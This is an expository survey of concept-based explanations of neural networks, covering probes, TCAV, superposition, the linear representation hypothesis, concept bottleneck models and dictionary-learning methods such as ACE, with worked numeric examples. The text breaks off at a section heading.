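# Concept-based explanations of neural networks: how concepts are found and how fine-grained they are

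## What a concept-based explanation is

A concept-based explanation accounts for a neural network's output in terms of properties people can recognise, such as "striped", "has a beak" or "written in French". To build one, researchers look for those properties in the numbers the network computes between its input and its output. The approach was developed around image classifiers in the late 2010s and has since spread to language models. It belongs to the field of explainable AI, where most standard methods instead explain an output in terms of the raw input, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a text.

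The saliency map is the usual example of such an input-level method. It estimates how sensitive a classifier's score for one class is to each pixel by passing gradients back from the output to the image, and it displays the result as a heat map over the image. *MACE* (2020) reports that these maps tend to highlight almost the entire object, and that the map for the predicted class is nearly identical to the map for any other class. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) describes a more basic difficulty, which is that showing where in an image a network responds does not show what it detects there.

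*Visual-TCAV* (2024), which introduces a method for scoring concepts on individual images, examines a photograph of an ox that a classifier labelled "dalmatian". A heat map over the animal's hide would not show whether colour, outline or fur caused the error. The method traces it to the concept "spotted", which accounts for more than half of the logit (the raw class score, before conversion to a probability) for "dalmatian". Someone debugging the classifier can then test whether spots also mislead it on other animals. The method also maps where each concept appears in the image, but it could identify this cause only because someone had thought to test for spots.

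### Activations, directions and probes

Each layer of a neural network turns a list of numbers from the previous layer into a new list. A layer's activation is the list it produces for a whole input or for part of one, such as an image patch or a word token, and each entry is the value of one neuron. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

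Suppose that a layer has two neurons, that a patch of zebra hide produces the activation (3, 1), and that "striped" corresponds to the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. We measure how striped the patch is by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, which gives 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. A patch of bare wall with the activation (1, −1) scores −0.2. We can also change the network's behaviour by adding the direction to an activation, which is called steering. Adding it twice to the zebra patch's activation gives (4.2, 2.6), which scores 4.6, and the later layers then compute their output as if the patch were more striped.

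One way to find the direction is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a labelled property from activations. Given enough patches that people have marked as striped or not striped, a linear probe learns a threshold and one weight per neuron, and the weights form the direction. With a threshold of 1, the probe in this example would classify the zebra as striped and the wall as not striped.

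A successful probe shows that information can be read from a network's activations, but not that later layers use it. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) criticize the literature for often conflating these two claims. Evidence for the second requires an intervention, such as changing the activations along the concept's direction and checking whether the output changes as expected.

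### From single neurons to directions

The simplest place to look for a concept is a single neuron. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) did this systematically in *Network Dissection*. They assembled Broden, a collection of images labelled for 1,197 visual concepts, ranging from colours and textures to objects and scenes. They ran the images through a network and recorded the output of every unit in its convolutional layers. Such a unit, or filter, is a neuron applied at every position of the image, so its output is a coarse map. For each unit, they took the regions where its activation was in its top 0.5 percent and compared them with the regions labelled for each concept. The score was the area of overlap divided by the total area the two sets of regions covered. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the score exceeded 0.04, a low threshold.

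They also tested whether random directions in activation space would match human concepts as well as individual neurons do. They applied a random rotation to the activations of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier. A rotation loses no information, and a compensating rotation in the next layer would leave the network's output unchanged. Yet the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80 percent, so in that network, neurons match human concepts much better than random directions do.

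This still falls short of one neuron per concept. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that even in ResNet, which scored as the most interpretable architecture, only a small fraction of units passed the threshold, and only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit. Bau and colleagues also kept only the top label when a unit detected several concepts, so their counts hid some of this overlap. Their own examples include a unit that responds to horses and dogs, and another that responds to white ellipsoids and jets.

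Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, argued that at least some concepts must be spread over combinations of filters, because a layer has far fewer filters than the network has concepts to represent. For each Broden concept, they learned a weight for every filter in a layer and compared the weighted combination with a single filter. On average the combination did better, by up to a factor of four for some colours. In tests of whether an image contained a concept, performance for most kinds of concept levelled off only at around 50 filters. Many filters also helped to encode several concepts. A list of weights, one per filter, is a direction in the sense of the zebra example, and this is roughly how the field moved from neurons to directions.

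A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard example, a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images optimised to activate the neuron contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts side by side, which suggests that the neuron is not responding to some subtle property that all three share.

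Neurons can still be useful units of explanation even when some are polysemantic. Researchers now commonly train small networks called sparse autoencoders to find better units than neurons. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in the feed-forward blocks of language models give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders.

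### Superposition and the linear representation hypothesis

A neuron can respond to unrelated concepts either because the layer represents more concepts than it has neurons or because the concepts' directions are tilted away from the neuron axes. To see the second case in the two-neuron layer, let "furry" have the direction (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to "striped". There are only as many concepts as neurons, and each concept can be read without disturbing the other. The first neuron's activation still rises with both concepts because both directions are tilted. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, therefore define superposition by the directions rather than by the behaviour of neurons, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues for the same distinction.

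Superposition is when a network represents more concepts than the layer has dimensions. If the example had a third concept, "metallic", along (0, 1), a patch that is only metallic would have the activation (0, 1), which reads 0.8 on "striped". This false reading is called interference, and some of it is unavoidable with three directions in a plane. Larger spaces can hold many concepts with little interference. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n.

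Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce this arrangement. They trained very small networks to compress five input properties, some more important than others, into two dimensions and then recover them. When the properties were seldom absent, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each property was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90 percent, it stored all five in a pentagon. Properties that rarely occur together rarely interfere with each other, so storing them close together does little harm. It is less certain that large language models do the same, though the idea is popular. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still class superposition in these models as a hypothesis, and note that polysemantic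 neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each property its own.

All of this arithmetic took for granted that a concept corresponds to a direction. That assumption is the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues split it into two parts: an activation breaks down into parts that can be understood independently (decomposability), and each part has its own direction (linearity). In symbols, an activation *h* is approximately a weighted sum,

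*h* ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …,

where each φ is a fixed direction and each α is the strength of that concept on the present input. The strong version of the hypothesis covers all concepts that a network uses, the weak version only some.

The strong version has known counterexamples; language models, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because any concept that doesn't fit can be left out of the "some". Lee, Canby and colleagues want researchers to state the model, layer, concept and data each time. A network trained on records of the board game Othello shows why the choice of concept matters. Whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent matched a direction, but whether it was black or white did not. Linear probes reached 99 percent accuracy on whose piece it was and only 62 to 75 percent on its color.

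Concept-based methods differ in how much of the linear representation hypothesis they assume. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) separates three meanings of "linear": a simple probe can read the concept, adding a direction can steer the output, and activations are additive mixtures of such directions. A method that starts from one named concept needs only a weak version of the hypothesis: the first property must hold for that concept, and so must the second if the method intervenes. Methods that rebuild whole activations from learned directions also rely on the third, which is a considerably stronger assumption. Neither kind strictly requires superposition, although superposition is the main reason to learn more directions than a layer has dimensions.

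### What counts as a concept

Definitions of a concept vary. Poeta and colleagues quote a very broad one, which includes abstractions of every kind, from colours and objects to ideas. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, by default take a concept to be a notion that natural language can describe. Barez and colleagues don't require this. They define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified across contexts, and a network may have some for which people have no words. Networks may well have such concepts, but readers also have to understand an explanation. For that purpose, a concept is a property that a person can recognise and that the explanation uses as a unit.

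A concept is easy to confuse with a class label, an input feature, a neuron or a direction. A class label, such as "Dalmatian", is one of the classifier's fixed outputs. A concept, such as "spotted", helps to explain the output and need not be an output itself. The same word can play both roles. For example, "dog" can be a label in one classifier and a useful concept for explaining another whose labels are breeds. An input feature is something like the brightness of one pixel, whereas "spotted" describes a pattern across many pixels. A neuron is one entry in an activation, and a direction is a weighted combination of neurons. A concept might be found in the network as either, but the concept itself is what the reader recognises. Much of the literature on language models uses "feature" for the direction, or for whatever the direction stands for, while writers on saliency maps use it for pixels.

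Concepts also differ in granularity, or how broad or narrow they are relative to a category people already use. A photograph of a terrier is also a photograph of a dog and of an animal. Relative to the everyday category "dog", "animal" is broader and "terrier" is narrower. The granularity needed depends on what is being explained. "Dog" may be enough to explain why a classifier did not choose "cat", but explaining why it chose one breed of terrier over another requires a concept narrower than "terrier".

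A network's concepts need not be at the same level of generality as the ones people use. The unit for horses and dogs, for example, falls between "dog" and "animal", at a level with no common name. The labels that units are compared with also depend on researchers' choices. Bau and colleagues merged the labels in Broden until each corresponded to an English word, ignoring distinctions such as left and right. A pixel on the left front leg of a black cat therefore carries the labels "cat", "leg" and "black", and no label would exactly match a unit that responded only to left front legs.

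### Models built to predict through concepts

Most of the methods above are post hoc, meaning they explain a network that is already trained. The designers of a concept bottleneck model instead choose a list of concepts in advance and train one layer to predict them, and the final prediction has to go through that layer. In a bird classifier, the layer might hold one number for a hooked beak and another for green wings, and the last stage would compute the species from such numbers. In *Show and Tell* (2025), the last stage is a weighted sum over a small set of concepts, so a person can look up which concepts count towards which class. Users can also correct a concept that the model got wrong and see how the prediction changes.

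The advantage of this design is that it builds in the link between concept and prediction, whereas a post-hoc method has to establish it. However, somebody usually has to supply the concepts and the labelled examples, and accuracy suffers if the list leaves out something the task needs. The predictions may also depend on more than the named concepts because of a problem called leakage, in which the number labelled "hooked beak" comes to carry other information during training that helps the last stage identify the species.

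### Named or discovered, one direction or a richer shape

Most methods in this field differ in two ways. The first is where the concept comes from. A person may name a concept and then look for it in the activations, as Bau and colleagues did, or an algorithm may extract candidates from unlabelled activations for people to name afterwards. Naming concepts first makes it clear what to look for but can miss any that nobody thought of. Extracting them can find unexpected concepts, but also candidates that nobody can interpret.

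The other contrast concerns how the concept is represented. A single direction gives one number per input and is easy to read and to steer with. Some concepts may not fit on a line, and for these researchers have tried regions, clusters, subspaces of several dimensions and curved surfaces. The two choices are independent, as these examples show:

| | One direction | A richer shape |
|---|---|---|
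| **Named by a person** | A concept activation vector, fitted to examples with and without the concept | A region with a curved boundary, fitted to the same kind of examples |
| **Discovered from activations** | One of the many directions that a sparse autoencoder learns | A cluster of similar activations |

Some methods combine discovering concepts with techniques first used for named ones. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026), for example, discovers concepts for each class without manual labels, then represents them by concept activation vectors, which were originally used for named concepts.

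"Concept-based" refers to the unit of an explanation and "direction-based" to its geometry. Many papers fit both labels because most concept methods use directions. Even a concept bottleneck model with one neuron per concept uses directions, namely the neuron axes. But the labels don't always apply together. A region with a curved boundary that captures "striped" is concept-based without being a direction. A direction can also steer a model reliably but match nothing a person can recognise, in which case it explains very little in terms of concepts.

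## Concepts named in advance

To look for a concept they have named, researchers must first define it in a form they can compare with activations, usually by supplying examples. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a popular method that uses such examples, called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). It measures whether a concept such as "striped" raises or lowers a classifier's score for a class such as "zebra".

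### How TCAV works

The user collects photographs of striped things, plus random photographs as counterexamples, runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one layer. The user then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The classifier's boundary is a flat surface in activation space, and the concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction at right angles to it, pointing towards the striped examples. The CAV is thus a linear probe's list of weights, scaled to length 1.

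The next step is to find out how the class score responds to this direction. For a given photograph, the gradient of the "zebra" score lists how fast the score would rise with each neuron's activation. Reading the gradient along the CAV, just as one reads an activation, gives the directional derivative, which is the rate at which the score would change if the activation moved a tiny step towards "striped". In symbols,

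*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*,

where *f*(*x*) is the layer's activation for image *x*, *h* is the rest of the network up to the class score, and *v* is the CAV.

Suppose the CAV in a two-neuron layer is (0.8, 0.6). On one zebra photograph the gradient is (0.6, −0.2), so the derivative is 0.48 − 0.12 = 0.36, and making the activations slightly more "striped" would raise the zebra score. On another the gradient is (0.1, −0.5), so the derivative is 0.08 − 0.30 = −0.22, and the same change would lower the score. The effect can differ between images because the later layers are not linear. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images with a positive derivative, which is one half for these two. It uses only the sign of each derivative, so 0.001 counts as much as 0.36, and the score measures how consistently a concept raises the class score.

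Any two sets of images yield a CAV, even two random ones, so the score needs a significance test. Kim and colleagues refit the CAV many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random counterexamples each time. They keep the concept only if the scores differ reliably from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) instead compares the scores with those of CAVs fitted to random images. This baseline is safer because a meaningless direction may not score exactly 0.5.

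The user can also choose the counterexamples instead of drawing them at random. For example, the user can put dotted and meshed images in the second set to separate "striped" from similar textures. Kim and colleagues call the result a relative CAV and use it in many of their experiments.

### The original tests

The method gave mostly unsurprising results on two well-known image classifiers, GoogleNet and Inception V3. "Striped" mattered for zebras and "red" for fire engines. "Dotted" also scored high for zebras in one layer, but the significance test removed it. Using only 30 search-engine pictures per concept, the method found that "arms" mattered more for the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts tried. This fitted an earlier finding that a network's synthetic image of a dumbbell included an arm. The method also linked the concept "female" to the class "apron".

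Agreement with expectations is weak evidence, because nobody knew what these networks relied on. Kim and colleagues therefore trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a one-word caption printed in it. During training, the captions were wrong at a different rate for each network. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions gave a rough measure of how much it relied on the picture. For cabs, all four relied mainly on the picture, and the TCAV scores matched. For cucumbers, reliance on the picture grew as the captions became less reliable, and so did the TCAV score for the picture. When fifty people used saliency maps for two of these networks to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right 52 percent of the time, barely better than guessing.

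The medical test used a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4 based on photographs of the retina. For grade 4, TCAV scores were high for the signs doctors look for and low for an irrelevant one. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm that points to a higher grade also scored fairly high, and the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor the researchers consulted said she would want the network to give that sign less weight. The TCAV scores were therefore evidence of a plausible cause for a known error, though confirming it would require changing how the network uses the sign and seeing whether the errors stopped.

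### Reading a concept and writing it

TCAV uses a classifier to find the direction that best separates striped images from others, then takes the derivative along that direction. This assumes that activations move in the same direction when an image becomes more striped, but they can move in quite a different one.

Suppose a layer's activations have the form *c*(1, 0) + *n*(1, 1), where *c* is the strength of the concept and *n* is unrelated noise, such as the lighting. The activation is then (*c* + *n*, *n*). Its dot product with the concept's own direction, (1, 0), is *c* + *n*, which mixes in the lighting. Its dot product with (1, −1) is (*c* + *n*) − *n* = *c*. A good classifier will therefore use (1, −1), which is 45 degrees away from (1, 0). But (1, −1) is the wrong direction to add to an activation to change only the concept, because adding it raises *c* by 2 and also lowers *n* by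 1, which changes the lighting.

This can make TCAV show an effect that doesn't exist. If a class score depends only on the second neuron, which encodes only lighting, its gradient is (0, 1). The derivative along (1, 0) is correctly zero. Along (1, −1) it is negative for every image, so the TCAV score is 0 and the concept appears to count against the class. The significance test would not detect the error, because refitting the classifier would give much the same direction and therefore the same wrong score.

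*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) proposes reversing the regression. A classifier predicts the label from the activations, whereas the paper's "pattern-based" CAV is found by predicting each neuron's activation from the label. With yes-or-no labels, this CAV is the mean activation of the examples minus the mean activation of the counterexamples. This difference also appears in the benchmarks discussed later. In the example above, the noise cancels and leaves (1, 0) if the average lighting is the same in both sets.

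The difference in means also works better when neurons' activations are on different scales. If one neuron's activations become 1,000 times larger, the component of the concept's direction along that neuron grows by the same factor. The same component of the difference in means also grows 1,000 times, but an unregularised logistic classifier's weight for that neuron shrinks by a factor of 1,000, which leaves its predictions unchanged. Rescaling the activations before fitting reduces this problem for classifiers, though Pahde and colleagues say that people who fit CAVs often skip this step.

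To compare the two kinds of CAV in real networks, the researchers needed concepts whose direction they could measure. They stamped times onto photographs of skin lesions, brightened hand X-rays, and used FunnyBirds, a set of synthetic birds whose parts can be swapped. They measured the true direction as the change in activation when they added the concept to an image. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 on all three datasets, the pattern-based CAV was closer to the true direction than the CAV made from a classifier's weights. As expected, the classifier's weights were better for separating images that contained the concept from those that didn't.

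The choice between pattern-based CAVs and classifier weights also affected TCAV scores. Each class of synthetic bird had a single defining part, so an accurate network had to use that part, and the part's TCAV score should have been far from 0.5. The scores were as far from 0.5 as possible in all three networks with pattern-based CAVs, but in only one with classifier weights.

In a harder test, the researchers tried to repair networks that had learned to treat the timestamp as a sign of melanoma. They retrained each network with a penalty on sensitivity along the CAV, then used a saliency method to estimate how much of the evidence for its predictions came from the timestamp. In VGG16, that share fell from 62 to 26 percent with the pattern-based CAV, but only to between 54 and 60 percent with CAVs from various classifiers. ResNet18's accuracy rose from 54 to 73 percent on images that all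 carried a timestamp but fell from 84 to 76 percent on clean images, and the timestamp's share of the evidence barely changed. Pahde and colleagues still favour classifier weights for detecting whether a concept is present.

Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, give every concept both directions: a decoding direction for reading and an encoding direction for writing. Their method works without concept labels. It learns a set of detectors such that each image patch activates only a few of them, and the detectors' weights are the decoding directions. It then estimates each encoding direction by

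*s* = cov(*x*, *z*) / var(*z*),

where *x* is a patch's activation and *z* is the detector's reading. In the two-neuron example, *z* = *c* and *x* = (*c* + *n*, *n*). If *c* and *n* are independent, the covariance of *x* with *z* is (var(*c*), 0), and dividing by var(*c*) gives (1, 0). The formula thus recovers the writing direction from the reading direction. A further term in the training objective links patches where the detectors are uncertain to uncertainty in the network's own prediction, which is meant to favour concepts that influence the output.

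On synthetic data, the method recovered the true pairs. In real vision networks, its concepts often matched human labels substantially better than those from two standard decompositions, principal component analysis and non-negative matrix factorisation. The two directions can also be used to explain a single prediction patch by patch. The decoding direction measures how much of "boat" a patch contains, the encoding direction measures how the class responds to "boat", and their product is that patch's contribution.

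Doumanoglou and colleagues measure the class's response with a test from *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2021). The test moves the activations a finite distance along the concept's direction and records how the prediction changes, whereas a gradient describes only an infinitesimal step. Doumanoglou and colleagues move the activations along the encoding direction instead of the classifier's weights, which Pfau and colleagues used.

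### The choice of examples

All these methods depend on the images the user supplies. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, explained the same scene classifier using two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal, and fitted CAVs for 32 concepts on each. Most CAVs detected their concepts well, with average scores of 92 on ADE20k and 88 on Pascal, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. But the cosine similarity between the two CAVs for the same concept averaged under 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. It was 0.27 for "ceiling" and slightly negative for "rock".

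The researchers suspect that the CAVs differ because the photographs show different things. Dogs appear in 12 percent of the Pascal images and 0.5 percent of the ADE20k ones, and Pascal's bedrooms are often close views of a person or animal on a bed. The two-neuron example shows how this could produce such different CAVs. When the noise runs along (1, 1), the best reading direction is (1, −1), and when it runs along (1, −1), the best reading direction is (1, 1). These two directions are at right angles, yet each recovers *c* exactly in its own collection, and the concept's own direction is (1, 0) in both. Low similarity between two CAVs is therefore a good reason to distrust a TCAV score based on only one collection, but it doesn't prove that the network represents the concept in two different ways.

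The choice of dataset can also change explanations that don't use CAVs. Ramaswamy and colleagues also fitted a simple model that predicts the classifier's output from the concepts labelled in each image. For the class "hockey arena", the most important concepts were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" with ADE20k, but "plaything" and "road" with Pascal.

One recommendation is to choose examples that resemble the network's training data. To check the match, one can retrain only the network's last layer on the chosen examples, with the network's own predictions as the targets. If even this layer, which has access to the full activations, cannot reproduce the predictions, an explanation limited to labelled concepts is unlikely to do so. The retrained layer reached 76 percent accuracy on ADE20k and 64 percent on Pascal.

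"Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations" also advises against explaining a class with concepts that are harder to learn than the class. One method it examined explained "bathroom" by "toilet", "shower", "countertop", "bathtub" and "screen door". All five were harder for a linear classifier to recognise than "bathroom", which casts doubt on whether the network detects them first and then infers the room. The rule may exclude some valid explanations, because a network could still combine several weak cues into a reliable prediction.

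Counterexamples can change a CAV's meaning just as much. Nicolson and colleagues fitted CAVs for 12 clinical concepts in a melanoma classifier. With random skin images as counterexamples, the CAVs were only 50 to 65 percent accurate. Using images that experts had marked as lacking the feature raised this to 60 to 75 percent, but the CAVs for opposite concepts were then often most similar to each other. The CAV for "regular vascular structures", for example, was more similar to the one for "irregular vascular structures" than to any other, probably because the two shared a set of counterexamples. They concluded that neither set of CAVs could support meaningful TCAV scores, even though the second set was more accurate.

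### Layers, correlated concepts and position

The same study describes three properties of CAVs that can mislead users even when the examples are good. First, a CAV belongs to one layer, and CAVs for the same concept in different layers can disagree. In a version of the classifier ResNet-50, CAVs for "striped" were over 96 percent accurate in every layer tested. In one late layer they had a positive effect on "tiger" and "leopard", but earlier layers showed no sensitivity to "striped". Nicolson and colleagues prove that two such CAVs can have identical effects only if the computation between the layers is a linear function plus a function that repeats each time the earlier layer's CAV is added to its input. Real networks are unlikely to meet that condition.

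A score for each pair of concept and class measures how far a network's layers agree on whether the concept's effect is positive or negative. It runs from 0, when the layers split evenly, to 1, when they all agree. The average for ResNet-50 was 0.87, but 14 percent of the pairs scored 0.5 or less, which means that at least a quarter of the layers contradicted the rest. Such contradiction is fairly uncommon, but a user who tests only one layer cannot detect it. Fitting CAVs in several layers makes it detectable.

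The second property is entanglement, where a CAV for one concept also responds to another. Kim and colleagues had already seen this when they ranked striped images by similarity to a CAV for "CEO" and pinstripes came first. Nicolson and colleagues studied it with Elements, a set of synthetic images of coloured and textured shapes. In one version, only triangles could be red. A network trained on it had to recognise striped triangles of any colour, yet "red" received a high TCAV score alongside "striped" and "triangle". The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so the researchers think it unlikely that it used redness. This is persuasive but not conclusive, because every red shape in that data was a triangle and the network could have used red as extra evidence.

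Comparing CAVs helps to reveal entanglement between concepts. As "red" and "triangle" became more strongly linked in the training data, their CAVs became more similar. Colours that could not occur together had CAVs that pointed partly away from each other, so the CAV for "red" also encoded "not blue" and "not green". A user who finds an unexpected similarity between two CAVs knows that a high score for one concept may be due to the other.

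The third problem is that a CAV can depend on where a concept appears in the image. TCAV joins the maps from all of a convolutional layer's filters into one long vector, so a CAV can give more weight to some positions than others. If all the examples have stripes on the right, the CAV will represent "stripes on the right". Plotting the size of the weights at each position reveals this, and randomly flipping the example images can reduce it. The same property can help show whether a network's response depends on a concept's position. In a network trained to recognise striped triangles on the left, CAVs for stripes on the left scored high, while those for stripes on the right often did no better than random ones.

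### Measuring several concepts together

Checking for entanglement can show that two concepts are mixed up, but not which of them the network relies on. The difference in means doesn't settle this either, because if striped images are usually brighter too, the difference will include brightness. Some researchers represent a concept as a region of activation space instead of a direction (discussed in a later section), but they also normally treat one concept at a time.

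*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) measures all the concepts jointly. For each layer, it estimates how much of the variance in the activations each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the class label. Suppose sex alone explains 30 percent of a layer's variance, income alone explains 12 percent, and the two together explain 31 percent. Both look important when tested separately, but the method attributes 30 percent to sex and only the additional 1 percent to income.

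With dozens of correlated concepts and thousands of neurons, the method needs an intermediate step. It finds the weighted mix of concepts and the direction in the activations that vary together most strongly, subtracts what they account for, and repeats until a new pair contributes less than 1 percent of the total covariance. Within each mix, it ranks the concepts by weight and credits each one only with the variance that higher-ranked concepts leave unexplained. It reports whatever remains as an unexplained share.

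The ranking is a convention, since the data cannot show which of two correlated concepts accounts for the variance they share. Assigning the shared variance to the stronger concept keeps false positives low, but a concept that the network uses could lose credit to a stronger one correlated with it. The method is therefore better suited to initial screening than to final conclusions, and Rane and colleagues recommend confirming the results with separate tests.

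The researchers first tested ICON on simulated images for which they could compute each concept's true importance. On a scale from 0 (exact agreement) to 1 (none), ICON's error in the layer before the output was 0.22, compared with 0.39 for the best of seven alternatives. At the output, ordinary multiple regression was slightly more accurate. When the researchers strengthened the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts, the importance that linear probes gave to the irrelevant concepts rose at least eightfold, while the importance ICON gave them rose by at most a fifth.

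The skin-lesion test is closer to a real audit. The classifier's training images contained no microscope lenses, so it could not have learned to rely on them. The researchers then added a lens to some test images, increasingly often to melanomas. In the network's last two layers, ICON always assigned the lens less than 1 percent of the importance, but the linear probe's figure rose to 12 percent as the correlation between lens and melanoma grew. A similar test with a timestamp included a CAV based on covariance, like the pattern-based kind. It assigned the timestamp about 9 percent when the correct figure was zero, so its correction for noise did not remove the effect of correlated concepts.

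These figures describe how much of a layer's variance a concept explains, not how much the concept affects the class score. Early layers of the clean network encoded the lens simply because it was visible in the images. That network had filtered the lens out by four layers before the output, whereas a network trained with the lens as a shortcut carried it through to the prediction. Users therefore have to follow a concept across layers rather than rely on a single layer.

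One network appeared to detect binge drinking from brain scans with 60 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent by chance. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to sex, while a linear probe also pointed to body mass index and past addiction. Retraining on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated cut the accuracy to 53 percent, which supports ICON's attribution. For a second network, which estimated people's age from brain scans, the probe ranked employment status and sex highest after age. ICON assigned almost no importance to either, and a statistical test found no significant link between either one and the network's estimate once age and the other leading concepts were held fixed.

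ICON needs only a few hundred labelled examples to give stable results, but, like CAVs, it assumes that concepts lie along directions and can measure only the concepts on the user's list. In the age network, 30 named concepts and age itself left about 22 percent of the variance in the output unexplained. That remainder could come from unlisted concepts or from listed ones that the network encodes nonlinearly, and the method cannot distinguish between these two sources.

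## Concepts discovered from activations

Discovery methods search a layer's activations for patterns that recur across many inputs, so they need no list of concepts. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed that the main methods are all forms of dictionary learning, which describes data as combinations of recurring elements.

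### Activations as codes times a dictionary

Suppose we run many inputs through a network and stack the activations into a matrix *A*, with one row per image, patch or word token and one column per neuron. Dictionary learning looks for two other matrices whose product is close to *A*:

*A* ≈ *ZD*.

Each row of *D*, the dictionary, is a direction in activation space. Each row of *Z* is a code, which lists the weight of each direction in the sum that rebuilds one activation. An atom is a direction together with the rule that sets its weight. The algorithm chooses *Z* and *D* to minimize the sum of squared differences between *A* and *ZD*.

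Different sets of atoms can fit the activations equally well, because one can mix the atoms in *D* into new ones and undo the mixing in the codes *Z* without changing the product. Every method therefore adds constraints, and these determine which patterns come out as concepts.

Three methods can code the activation (2, 1), from a layer with two neurons, in different ways. In *K*-means clustering, the atoms are the centres of clusters, and each code selects only one atom, with a weight of 1. If the centres are (2, 0) and (0, 2), the activation is coded as the first, which is nearer, with a squared error of 1. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows any mixture of atoms as long as no number in *Z* or *D* is negative. With the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), the code is (2, 1) and the error is 0. Principal component analysis (PCA) allows negative numbers but requires perpendicular atoms. With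 the atoms (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), the code is (2.12, 0.71) and there is no error apart from rounding.

Each constraint is an assumption about how the network stores concepts. Clustering assumes that each input contains one concept and that activations with the same concept gather around a typical point. It can represent a patch containing both fur and grass only by giving the combination its own cluster. PCA assumes that concepts lie at right angles to each other and that the important ones vary most. If every photograph of a dog shows its head, the head adds little variation and PCA may miss it. PCA's reconstructions of activations can also contain negative values, which many layers never produce because they end in a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

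NMF treats each activation as a sum of concepts, each present in some amount or absent, so one concept never cancels another. The method therefore works only on layers without negative activations. It favours atoms that stand for parts of an object, and these atoms need not be perpendicular.

Fel and colleagues compared clustering, PCA and NMF on the next-to-last layer of three image classifiers, using ten classes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In ResNet-50, PCA had the lowest relative error, at 0.54, followed by NMF at 0.57 and clustering at 0.66. They also repeated the extraction on different subsets of the images and measured how much the atoms changed, where 0 means no change. Clustering scored 0.08, NMF 0.14 and PCA 0.38. They recommend NMF as the best compromise. Neither measure tests whether people can understand the atoms. The designers of the individual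 methods tested that with volunteers.

### ACE: clustering pieces of images

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani et al., 2019) introduced ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), which explains one class at a time. To explain "police van", ACE takes about 50 photographs of police vans and divides each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. The three sizes are meant to capture objects, parts and textures. ACE resizes every segment to the dimensions of a full image, runs it through the classifier and records the activation in a late layer. It then clusters the activations and discards segments that lie far from their cluster's centre. Asphalt forms a cluster because it appears in almost every photograph, while grass that appears in only one does not. Finally, ACE ranks the clusters by their TCAV scores.

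The user names no concepts but does choose the segment sizes, which limit how fine-grained the results can be.

The researchers applied ACE to 100 ImageNet classes in the Inception V3 classifier, and some results were ones a person might not have tested for. For "basketball", the players' jerseys ranked above the ball. The researchers then checked 50 training photographs of basketball and found a jersey in 48.

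About 30 people took part in two tests of whether the clusters made sense. In the first, they had to pick out the one image of six that was conceptually different from the rest. They were right 99 percent of the time for ACE's concepts and 97 percent for hand-labelled concepts from Broden, the dataset used in *Network Dissection*. The test shows that the clusters were coherent, but both scores are too close to 100 percent to tell whether ACE's concepts were more coherent than the hand-labelled ones.

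In the second test, participants saw four segments from one concept next to four random segments from the same class. They chose the concept's segments as more meaningful 95.6 percent of the time, then described them in one word. On average, 56 percent of participants used the most common word or a synonym. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". The two groups apparently recognised the same thing but disagreed about how broad it was.

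### ICE: concepts that add up

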